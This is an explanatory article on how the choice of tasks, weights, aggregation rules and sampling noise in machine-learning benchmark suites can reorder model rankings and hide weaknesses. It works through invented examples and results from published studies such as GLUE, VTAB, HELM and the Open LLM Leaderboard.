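# How the make-up of a benchmark suite changes model rankings and hides weaknesses

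## What is a benchmark suite, and how does it produce a ranking?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a test that many models take under the same rules so that people can compare their results. A benchmark suite is a fixed set of test tasks whose organisers report the results together, often as one score per model. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual components as a collection of datasets, a metric for each task, and a criterion for summarising performance across all the tasks. Sorting the models by that summary produces a ranking, which the organisers normally post on a public leaderboard.

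According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers use benchmarks to compare models, measure performance, track progress and identify weaknesses, and people tend to see them as a cheap and quick way to do all four. A single overall score per model works fairly well for comparing models and tracking progress, but it is nearly useless for finding weaknesses. Much of the trouble with suites comes from readers who take a good overall score as evidence that a model has few weaknesses.

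### From single tests to composite indices

Researchers moved from single datasets, such as the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, to collections of them. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English sentence-understanding tasks and ranked systems by their average score. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 points, above the estimated human score of 87.1, so *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the two hardest tasks and added six new ones. For computer vision, *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) assembled the 19 image tasks known as VTAB. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), then tested 30 language models on 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a given domain and language. Until then, the average model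 had results on only 17.9% of them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, ran its Open LLM Leaderboard for such models. HELM's rankings are now a historical record because its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards from June 2026.

A composite index combines whole benchmarks, some of which are themselves suites. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The practical reason for building such an index is saturation. Once every strong model scores near full marks, a benchmark no longer separates them, and its harder successor has few results for older models. There is also some evidence that using a single number is reasonable. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, although this figure is raised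 by the benchmarks being inputs to the index. The weakest correlation was 0.46. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and say that they chose one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one.

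### From answers to a ranking

The smallest unit of a benchmark suite is the item, a single question or problem within a task. In a multiple-choice test, the grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the task score is the share of right answers. Free-form answers need a different grading method. For WildBench, a test of dialogue, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) used three judge models, which are language models that grade another model's answers. Each judge marked a reply from 1 to 10 using a checklist, and the reply's score was the average of the three marks.

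Even a simple share of right answers assumes that all questions are equally informative about the ability being tested. *Position* (2025) traces this assumption to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. A question that every model answers correctly counts as much toward the task score as one that only some models get right.

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns a model's task scores into one overall score or rank. The most common rule is the mean, which is the sum of the task scores divided by the number of tasks. GLUE and SuperGLUE both weight every task equally, and Wang and colleagues explained that they lacked a fair criterion for weighting SuperGLUE's tasks differently. But GLUE's test sets differ greatly in size, so their items have very unequal weights. The smallest, a pronoun task called WNLI, has 146 items, while the largest,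 on duplicate questions from the website Quora, has 391,000. Each task supplies a ninth of the overall score, so one WNLI item affects the total about as much as 2,700 Quora items. Choosing a suite's composition, meaning which tasks and items it contains and in what proportions, therefore also sets their weights, even if unintentionally.

Zhai and colleagues are unusually explicit about what such a mean estimates. In words, their definition reads:

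score of a method = the average, over tasks drawn from a distribution P, of its test performance after it learns from n labelled examples of the task

Informally, P covers the tasks that a human can solve from visual input alone. Nobody can draw tasks at random from such a population, so VTAB averages scores over 19 hand-picked ones: seven with ordinary photographs, four with specialist images such as medical scans, and eight on the structure of a scene, such as counting objects or judging depth. The structure tasks make up 42% of the VTAB score. Another team with the same definition of P could defensibly have picked five or twelve structure tasks instead of eight.

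A mean also needs task scores that share a scale. Marks from 1 to 10 would swamp accuracies between 0 and 1, so Xu and colleagues first mapped WildBench's 1 to 0 and its 10 to 1. A normalised mean is a mean over scores that have gone through some such conversion. One common conversion sets zero at the level that guessing would reach, which is 25% on a four-option test:

normalised score = (score − guessing level) / (full marks − guessing level)

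On that test a raw 70% becomes 60%, and a raw 25% becomes nothing at all.

A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. It ignores how far apart the scores are. HELM originally ranked models this way, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes. *fev-bench* (2025), a suite for time-series forecasting, counts a tie as half a win and includes a proof that ranking by win rate always gives the same order as ranking by average rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) counts ties as full wins and counts each model as beating itself, so its win rates are higher. Xu and colleagues went back to the mean score in 2025 because a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and because small score differences can invert ranks.

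Indices face a further difficulty, which is that most models have taken only some of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible pairs. A plain mean over whatever each model happened to take would favour models with easy tests on their record. Their method instead estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so as to make the predicted scores fit the known ones:

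predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a capability increase of about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

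The last step is to sort the models by score, which produces a ranking that doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Xu and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674, but a reader who sees only the ranks can't tell how small that gap is.

### Three models on four tasks

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Three models, A, B and C, are tested on a suite of four tasks, each scored out of 100.

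| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Code | Long documents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 90 | 60 | 68 |

A leads. Now suppose that the organisers had left out one task, and that the models are exactly as they were.

| Task left out | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 | A, B, C |
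| Knowledge | 63.3 | 68.7 | 70.7 | C, B, A |
| Maths | 65.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | C, B, A |
| Code | 66.7 | 69.3 | 60.7 | B, A, C |
| Long documents | 85.0 | 70.0 | 70.7 | A, C, B |

Each of the three models comes first in at least one row. A rank reversal occurs when two models swap order although neither has changed, and the table contains many. The example was designed to produce reversals, with close means and different strengths, but rankings on real leaderboards also depend on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports six different winners on SuperGLUE across the 70 ways of keeping four of its eight tasks.

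The aggregation rule can also change the ranking, even when all four tasks are kept. By mean win rate, A still leads with 0.625, against 0.5 for B and 0.375 for C. But if the long-documents task is a four-option test, A's score of 25 is no better than guessing. Normalising that one task, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 100, gives A 0, B 54.7 and C 46.7. The mean scores become 63.8 for A, 66.2 for B and 64.7 for C, and A drops from first to last.

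A rank correlation expresses how far two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau works on pairs of models: take the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and subtract the share that they put in opposite orders. Leaving out code swaps A and B and disturbs no other pair, so tau between the old and new rankings is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. Leaving out knowledge turns the whole list round, and tau is −1. Spearman's rho works on places:

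rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models. Leaving out code gives a rho of 0.5. For a real figure, *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agent benchmarks, yields an ordering of 74 models that agrees with the Epoch index at a rho of 0.84. That is high. It is also compatible with a different model in first place, because rho takes in the whole list and the top is a small part of it.

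The example also shows that an overall score can hide a weakness, which is a separate problem from whether the order is stable. Model A has the best mean in the suite but fails three-quarters of the long-documents task. This is called masking: a good overall score hides a weakness on some tasks. At least in a table this small, readers can find the weakness by checking the score profile, which is the list of a model's results task by task.

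Masking and an unstable ranking can each occur without the other. If A's scores on knowledge, maths and code rose to 95 each, A would have the highest four-task average and would still lead whichever task the organisers left out. Yet that average would still hide its score of 25 on the fourth task. Now compare B with a fourth model, D, that scores 72, 70, 66 and 67. B's four-task average is a quarter of a point higher, but D leads if maths is removed. Neither model has a serious weakness, so a buyer could reasonably choose either.

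So checking for one of these problems does not rule out the other. GLUE is a real example of masking. In 2019, its top score was above the human estimate, but Wang and colleagues reported when they introduced SuperGLUE that models performed near or even below chance on some linguistic phenomena in GLUE's separate diagnostic set. How much such a gap matters depends on the use. A's score of 25 matters to a firm that wants contracts read, but not to one that only wants short emails drafted.

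### How each model was prepared

Each of the twelve scores in the example depends on both the model and the adaptation method, which is how somebody made a pretrained model do the task. In vision, the simplest method is to freeze the model's weights and train a small classifier on its outputs. If that classifier is linear, it is called a linear probe. Fine-tuning continues to train the model's own weights on data for the task. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned because it tends to work best, and warned that linear evaluation leads to different conclusions. With language models, testers more often leave the weights unchanged and put instructions, perhaps with a few solved examples, into the prompt. The harness, which is the software around the model during the test, then supplies the prompt and any tools, and extracts the final answer from what the model writes.

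Liang and colleagues made standard preparation one of the three elements of HELM because earlier results mixed different methods. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, some published accuracies came from fine-tuned models and others from prompted ones, all under the same task name. Even among prompted results, changing only the details of the prompting could move one model's score on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Standard conditions remove that confusion, but they do not make the comparison neutral. Liang and colleagues caution that some models may suit a given prompt or method better than others.

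In the three-model example, a far smaller effect would change which model leads. If A lost five points on any one task, its mean would fall to 68.75 and B would lead. A poor answer-extraction rule could cause that loss. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes put the required closing sentence in bold or wrapped it in mathematical markup. The official rule failed to match these answers, so they rewrote it.

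Xu and colleagues also compared their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with the test's own leaderboard. Their run put Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of DeepSeek v3, by 0.729 to 0.688, while the leaderboard had DeepSeek v3 ahead, by 0.759 to 0.703. They used a sample of 1,000 of the 12,000 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the gap between the two models shifted by nearly ten points, more than a sample of that size would normally produce. Because this is a single benchmark, the reversal can't come from the choice of tasks or from how scores are combined across benchmarks.

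## How much does a ranking change when the tasks change?

Even when every model's preparation stays fixed, a change of tasks can reverse two models, and a little arithmetic shows when. Take a suite that ranks by the mean over k tasks. Model A leads model B by g points in the mean, and by d points on the one task that the organisers drop. A's lead summed over all k tasks is kg, so on the remaining tasks

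new gap = (kg − d) / (k − 1)

B overtakes A exactly when d is greater than kg. In the invented four-task suite, A led B by one point, so B went ahead whenever the organisers dropped a task on which A was more than four points better. In a suite of 36 tasks with the same one-point lead, B would go ahead only if A was more than 36 points better on the dropped task. Dropping a task is therefore more likely to change a ranking when the mean scores are close, the models have different strengths, and the suite has few tasks. Finding out how often real leaderboards meet these conditions would require data.

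### Leaving tasks out of established suites

Dehghani and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically. They used fixed sets of scores, so only the choice of tasks varied. Their SuperGLUE data covered 55 language models, many of which were variants of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The 70 combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three.

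The count of top-three orders exaggerates how much the ranking changes, because one swap between second and third place is enough to create a new order. The number of different winners, six among 55 candidates, is a better measure. Even that figure comes from dropping half the suite, which is a bigger change than most organisers would make. Dehghani and colleagues also list eleven sample combinations of tasks for a smaller set of architectures, and four architectures each come first at least once. In the three combinations with four or more tasks, though, first place always goes to the Switch Transformer or to a mixture-of-experts model, which are closely related.

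They then measured how well the ranking on a single task agrees with the ranking on the whole suite. If there are no ties, a Kendall's tau of t means that the two rankings put a share (1 − t)/2 of all pairs of models in opposite orders. The last column of this table gives that share. RL Unplugged is a suite for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to play games or control simulated bodies from recorded data alone.

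| Suite | Models or methods | Average tau, one task against the whole | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 55 | 0.65 | 18% |
| VTAB | 32 | 0.60 | 20% |
| RL Unplugged, control tasks | 7 | 0.54 | 23% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 0.49 | 26% |

So someone who uses the overall score to choose between two models for one task will pick the worse one about a fifth to a quarter of the time. The figure for a new task is probably higher, because each task here also counts towards the overall score.

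The winner on VTAB depends on which tasks are included, and, as noted earlier, another team could defensibly have picked five or twelve structure tasks instead of eight. Natural photographs, specialist images and structure tasks each had a different winner, and the ranking on structure tasks alone had a tau of about 0.7 with the full ranking. Of the 32 models, 12 came first on at least one of the 19 tasks, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks. A few tasks correlated negatively with the overall score. One of them involves estimating the distance of objects in computer-drawn scenes, and VTAB uses the same scenes for a counting task, so those images count twice.

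Long Range Arena tests Transformers on long inputs. Of the eleven models compared, BigBird, a Transformer built for long documents, had the best mean score over five tasks without coming first on any of them. Four other models shared the first places, but BigBird led overall because it did fairly well on every task. Removing the task on nested list operations puts the Sparse Transformer first and BigBird third, while removing the path-finding task instead puts the standard Transformer first. Dehghani and colleagues tabulate 26 combinations of the tasks, and seven of the eleven models come first in at least one.

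Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight GLUE tasks they counted require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. That format suits models that can attend to both pieces at once, as Transformers do. They speculate that a suite of equally reasonable single-text tasks might have encouraged a different line of architectures. Reshuffling GLUE's own tasks can't reveal this kind of composition effect, because nearly all of them share the same format.

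### Counting one ability twice

A suite can also contain tasks that are too similar. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) asked how many independent differences between models a set of scores reflects. Their main case is version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,576 models and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning problems), MATH, GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro.

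Their measure, effective dimensionality, starts from a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Subtracting each row's mean removes differences in difficulty and leaves only the differences between models. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the independent directions along which the models vary. Each direction has a singular value σ, and σ² is proportional to the variance along it. The effective dimensionality is

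ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

ED is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and K if K directions share it equally. Equivalently, ED = 1/Σp², where p is each direction's share of the total variance. On the leaderboard, the strongest direction has 75.6% of the variance, so its squared share is 0.57. The squared shares of the other five add up to about 0.03, so ED is 1/0.60, or about 1.7 out of a possible 6.

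Part of the reason is that BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman's rho of 0.96. Each makes up a sixth of the overall score, so whatever ability they share counts for a third of it, twice as much as the ability to follow instructions, which IFEval tests. Including both tests gives reasoning and knowledge this double weight, even if nobody intended it. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, whereas removing IFEval changes it by 0.30.

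Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the ranking as a whole very little, with a tau of 0.946 between the old and new rankings. But the leader falls to fourth place, and a variant of Qwen2.5-72B takes first. A tau of 0.946 means that 2.7% of pairs change order, which is still some 280,000 pairs among 4,576 models. Tau stays high whatever happens at the top because most pairs consist of two models far apart, and few changes of tasks would reverse their order.

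Which benchmarks are dropped matters more than how many. Dropping IFEval alone lowers tau to 0.83, while dropping both GPQA and MuSR lowers it only to 0.943. That is the highest tau for any four of the six benchmarks, and the lowest is 0.764. The best four include both BBH and MMLU-Pro, because a shorter suite has to repeat the full suite's double counting to reproduce its ranking. Agreement with the full ranking is therefore a poor test of a shorter suite's quality, since the full ranking is not ground truth.

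Sha and Zhao also kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. When every division of the weights was equally likely, the winner changed in 38% of trials and 23 different models reached first place. Many of those divisions put nearly all the weight on one or two tests, which no organiser would choose. When the weights stayed close to equal, the winner still changed in 12% of trials. The 12% figure is probably the better guide to real disagreements between organisers, although it too depends on an assumption about how far reasonable people would depart from equal weights.

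The model that ranks first under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth of the list, but 440 models would be better choices for a buyer who wants one for mathematics.

Topic labels are a poor guide to which tests duplicate each other. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but its subject scores have an ED of only 1.1, and the rankings for maths and physics correlate at 0.99. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but its results vary much more. When Sha and Zhao drew 100 of its problems from one software library, ED was about 18, compared with 19 for problems from seven libraries.

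#### The dependence on which models take part

The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are in the sample. MATH and MuSR scores have a correlation of about 0.5 across the full leaderboard, but −0.64 in a curated set of 188 models. Sha and Zhao call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses the association found within them.

The sign matters because it limits what any overall score can do. Standardise two scores so that each has a variance of 1, and call their correlation ρ. Their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each score, so its correlation with each is

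(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

No other positive weights would raise the lower of the combined score's correlations with the two separate scores. If the two scores correlate at −0.64, that lower correlation can be at most 0.42, so a combined score would reflect neither ability well. If they correlate at 0.5, it can reach 0.87. These figures are approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the inputs are rank correlations.

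Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but the signs still differ when they hold size constant. The correlation is then −0.63 in the curated set and +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size. The choice of the 188 models, which over-represents well-known ones, is a likelier cause, and Sha and Zhao allow that selection or training style may play a part.

They are cautious about ED for the same reason. Its value for the six scores ranges from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subpopulations of models, and they recommend it for detecting redundancy, not for counting abilities. Two tests may also measure different skills that current models acquire together. If a future model learned only one of those skills, dropping the "duplicate" test would hide the difference. The evidence that BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap is stronger, since their correlation is between 0.88 and 0.97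 in all seven subpopulations.

### When the organisers change the tasks

Revisions to live leaderboards are a more realistic case than deleting half a suite. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines several evaluations into its Intelligence Index, which it revised four times between June and September 2026. Several changes concern agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work over many steps.

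| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | Newer versions of three evaluations, one evaluation out, more weight on agentic tasks |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New grader models, newer version of the banking-service test τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase (office work) and GDP.pdf (long documents) in, GPQA Diamond out, more weight on private test sets, new grading infrastructure |
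| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of 2.1, AutomationBench-AA in place of τ³-Banking |

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63 under version 4.1.1 of its index. Under version 4.3, the leading models scored 53. The top score fell because the newer version contains harder tasks, not because the models became worse, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

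The order is harder to interpret. Under version 4.1.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 reportedly scored 62 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61. In September, Artificial Analysis had Astra sharing the lead with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra appears to have overtaken Muse Spark, but the new tasks may not be the cause, because the weights and the grading also changed, according to the Artificial Analysis changelog for version 4.2. The original gap was also small, and because the scores are rounded, it could have been close to zero. Many current models also run at several levels of reasoning effort, which affect their scores. A fair test would run both models at fixed settings, with the same graders, and change only the tasks.

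The step from 4.2 to 4.3 comes closer to such a test, because both changes that Artificial Analysis listed replaced tasks. The August patch, by contrast, barely changed the set of evaluations. Artificial Analysis reported that better grading raised scores slightly and that rankings stayed largely consistent. So part of any change in results between versions can come from the grading.

The weights have kept changing too. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave scientific reasoning 20% of the index, split equally between two tests. By November the index had reached version 5.0. According to Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, this version gives 25% each to science, knowledge work, coding and general abilities. A model that is unusually strong in science gains from that change without improving.

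### Evidence that rankings can be stable

Rankings were more stable in two recent benchmarks of models that interpret brain recordings. In *NeuralBench*, Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) compared 14 neural networks on 36 tasks using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. The Core version of the benchmark uses one dataset per task, and the Full version uses up to 24. The rankings from the two versions agree at a tau of 0.926.

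This is good evidence that one well-chosen dataset can replace several, but weaker evidence about the effect of changing the tasks. Both versions cover the same 36 tasks, most tasks have only one dataset in either version, and each task keeps the same weight however many datasets it has. High agreement was therefore close to guaranteed. Even so, the small network CTNet overtook LUNA, a larger pretrained model, for third place. The broader claim that pretrained models beat specialised ones depends on gaps about the size of the one between these two models.

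Rankings on individual tasks were much less stable than the overall ranking. In one task, a model must work out which flickering light a person is looking at. Large pretrained models mostly led on two of the task's datasets, and specialised networks led on another. On three more, a simple method with hand-designed features beat all or most of the others. In a suite with only one of these datasets, that dataset's winner would have appeared as the winner of the whole task.

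Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026) ranked ten models on the 22 independent tasks in *fNIRSAtlas*, a benchmark based on near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. They then drew 1,000 random sets of five tasks and compared the ranking from each set with the full ranking. The median Spearman's rho was 0.92, and the middle 95% of values ran from 0.67 to 0.99.

If the best of ten models falls to fourth place and the others keep their order, rho is 0.93, about the same as for a typical set of five tasks. If it falls to eighth, rho is 0.66, and an unlucky set of five tasks can score that low. BenchNIRS, an earlier benchmark in the same field, had five tasks, and the ranking on those tasks correlated with the full ranking at 0.78.

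### Changed tasks or chance?

Many of these reversals may be between models whose scores do not differ significantly. With five tasks, Mäkelä and Ruotsalo found a significant difference in a median of 2 of the 45 pairs of models. With all 22 tasks, they found one in 15 pairs, but not in the other two-thirds. When two models without a significant difference swap places, the new tasks may have revealed a real difference in strengths, or the order may have been arbitrary from the start.

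To judge which, we need to know how much a ranking moves when the kind of task stays the same. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *HELM Capabilities*, measured this by resampling the items within a benchmark. They drew 268 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 entries on that draw. They repeated this process for a total of 5,000 draws. They drew fewer than 500 problems each time because the usual method, which resamples the full number, is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

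Two entries tied for first place on the real leaderboard with 79.2%. In the resamples, they came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26.4% of the time. By the team's criterion, 13 entries belong in a leading group that the benchmark cannot reliably put in order. Of 14 benchmarks, 12 had a leading group of more than one model. The problem was worst on an instruction-following test with only 50 items, where the leading group included 19 of 81 models.

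Chance also inflates the winner's score, because coming first takes some luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate that the inflation on SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check their method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's items and scored them on the other half. Correcting for the inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

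Adding more items of the same kind reduces sampling noise but doesn't fix a skewed composition. Halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many items. A suite with a million knowledge questions and no coding problems would rank models very precisely, but only on knowledge. The resampling gives a minimum for the uncertainty in a ranking, because it takes the benchmark's mix of items as given and leaves out the variation that would come from running the models or the judges again.

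The six SuperGLUE winners and the changed leader on the Open LLM Leaderboard reflect both real differences in strengths and chance. Neither study resampled items to check whether the competing leaders differed by more than chance. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR across all 4,576 models. Such weak correlations between whole tasks suggest that real differences in strengths play a part, although noise in the task scores also lowers the correlations.

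### Which places move most

Rankings change least near the bottom. In the SuperGLUE task combinations that Dehghani and colleagues list, three of the weaker architectures never reach the top five. The researchers conclude that benchmark suites are quite good at filtering out models that do poorly on most tasks. If a model trails by a wide margin on nearly every task, removing any one of them won't lift it out of the bottom ranks.

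Models change rank the most where their scores are close together. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. Chance also moves closely scored models more. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders could plausibly rank anywhere from 1st to 6th, and the entries tied for ninth anywhere from 5th to 21st.

Models at the top move fewer places, but those moves decide which model gets called the best. The strongest models also seem to differ from one another in more ways than those just below them. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated ED for 500 models at a time, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suspect that developers at the frontier train their models for different purposes, though they did not test this. Dropping a task can reverse the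 order of two models when their scores are close and their strengths differ.

When the tasks change only slightly, the set of top models changes less than the order within it. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten when MMLU-Pro was removed. Only five stayed when the suite was reduced to IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which Sha and Zhao chose because they overlap least.

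## Can a better way of combining scores fix the ranking?

Organisers can't do much about models having close scores and different strengths, but they choose the rule for combining scores. Several research groups have looked for a rule that would make the ranking less arbitrary, and most borrow from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a suite as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

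Some suites fit this analogy better than others. HELM's original mean win rate used only the order of the models on each task, as a ranked ballot does. Zhang and Hardt call this kind of suite ordinal. They call GLUE's kind cardinal, because GLUE averages scores and so the size of each lead matters.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for ordinal suites. In their version, no rule can satisfy all four of these:

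- Non-dictatorship: no single task fixes the overall order regardless of the other tasks.
- Pareto efficiency: if one model ranks above another on every task, it also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two, and not on which other models are in the comparison.
- Universality: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

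Mean win rate fails the independence condition because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks.

| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order once model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

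At first, model 1 wins ten comparisons (six against model 2 and four against model 3), model 2 also wins ten, and model 3 wins seven. Zhang and Hardt count each model among its own rivals, so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, and the first two models tie. Adding model 4 gives model 1 six more wins and model 2 nine more, so their win rates become 16/36 and 19/36, and model 2 leads. The paper's figure of 17/36 for model 1 is a miscount, but model 2 leads either way.

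Adding model 4 changes which model ranks first, even though models 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same order relative to each other on all nine tasks. Model 4 is worse than model 2 on every task, so there is no reason to choose it.

An alternative is to compare the models two at a time and rank the one that wins on a majority of tasks higher. A third model then can't change the result for any pair. But in this example the method produces no ranking, because model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle.

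Arrow's theorem doesn't cover the mean score, and adding a new model can't change another model's mean. But even when all the tasks share a scale, a ten-point gain on any task raises the mean by the same amount, although ten points may be easy to gain on one task and very hard to gain on another.

### Diversity and sensitivity

The theorem says only that some failure is possible, so Zhang and Hardt set out to measure how unstable real suites are. They compare two quantities. Diversity measures how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, add up each model's places over all the tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

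diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders are random. In the nine-task example with three models, the places add up to 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96, which is near the maximum.

Sensitivity measures how far the overall ranking moves when somebody makes changes that should not matter. For cardinal suites, the change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays correct, a model's expected score on that task becomes

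new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × p

where p is the score that any model would get against random answers. Every model's score shrinks towards p by the same factor, so the order on that task stays the same. Zhang and Hardt then search for the values of α, one per task, that change the overall ranking the most.

For ordinal suites, the researchers keep the top fifth of the models, then search the other four-fifths for the set of models that would most change the order of that top fifth if added.

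They report the disturbance as τ, which here is a distance, the share of model pairs that change order. It is 0 when the two rankings are the same and 1 when they are opposite, so a distance of d corresponds to an ordinary Kendall's tau of 1 − 2d. They also report the largest move by any single model, as a fraction of the largest move possible. The table converts both figures for three of the seven cardinal suites.

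| Suite | Diversity | Distance | Ordinary tau | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.76 | about 9 places out of 27 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.78 | about 62 places out of 86 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (first version) | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.08 | about 85 places out of 99 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst choice of noise produces a ranking almost unrelated to the original. Zhang and Hardt attribute the difference from GLUE to more varied tasks and looser rules for entering models. Their selection of models probably contributes too, because they used only the leaderboard's top 100. These models have similar averages, so one that scores lower on some tasks must score higher on others, which makes the tasks' rankings differ more.

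Diversity and distance correlate at 0.96 across the seven cardinal suites. The correlation is 0.61 across eleven ordinal suites, including three drawn from HELM and seven from its counterpart for image generators. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the ordinal figure is lower partly because they had to fill in missing scores. They conclude that a suite cannot be both diverse and stable.

### Are the changes really irrelevant?

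The term p in the noise formula is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare their means. The ranking then depends only on the sum of each model's old scores, with each score multiplied by its task's α. Adding noise to a task therefore has the same effect on the ranking as giving that task less weight.

The invented suite of four tasks shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the knowledge task has four options and that half of its answers become random. Model A's score on it drops from 90 to 57.5, B's from 70 to 47.5 and C's from 60 to 42.5. A is still the best at knowledge, but the means are now 61.9 for A, 63.4 for B and 63.6 for C, which reverses the ranking. This change is relevant to anyone who needs a knowledgeable model, because knowledge now counts for half as much.

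The measured sensitivities also describe a worst case. Zhang and Hardt let α go down to 0.01 or lower, so one task could weigh a hundred times as much as another. Sha and Zhao's random weights, which stayed close to equal, are a better guide to ordinary disagreements between organisers. But even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay correct, so no task could weigh more than twice as much as another, 13% of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order, and one model moved about 45 places.

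Part of the trade-off between diversity and sensitivity follows from their definitions. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no set of positive weights can change that order, so a suite with no diversity has no sensitivity either. If one task ranks two models in the opposite order from the other tasks, enough weight on that task will reverse them overall. The correlation of 0.96 may also be inflated. Zhang and Hardt plotted the real suites alongside two artificial ones, a single task copied 100 times and a set of random scores, and fitted their trend line through all the points. If the correlation also includes the artificial suites, they would raise it.

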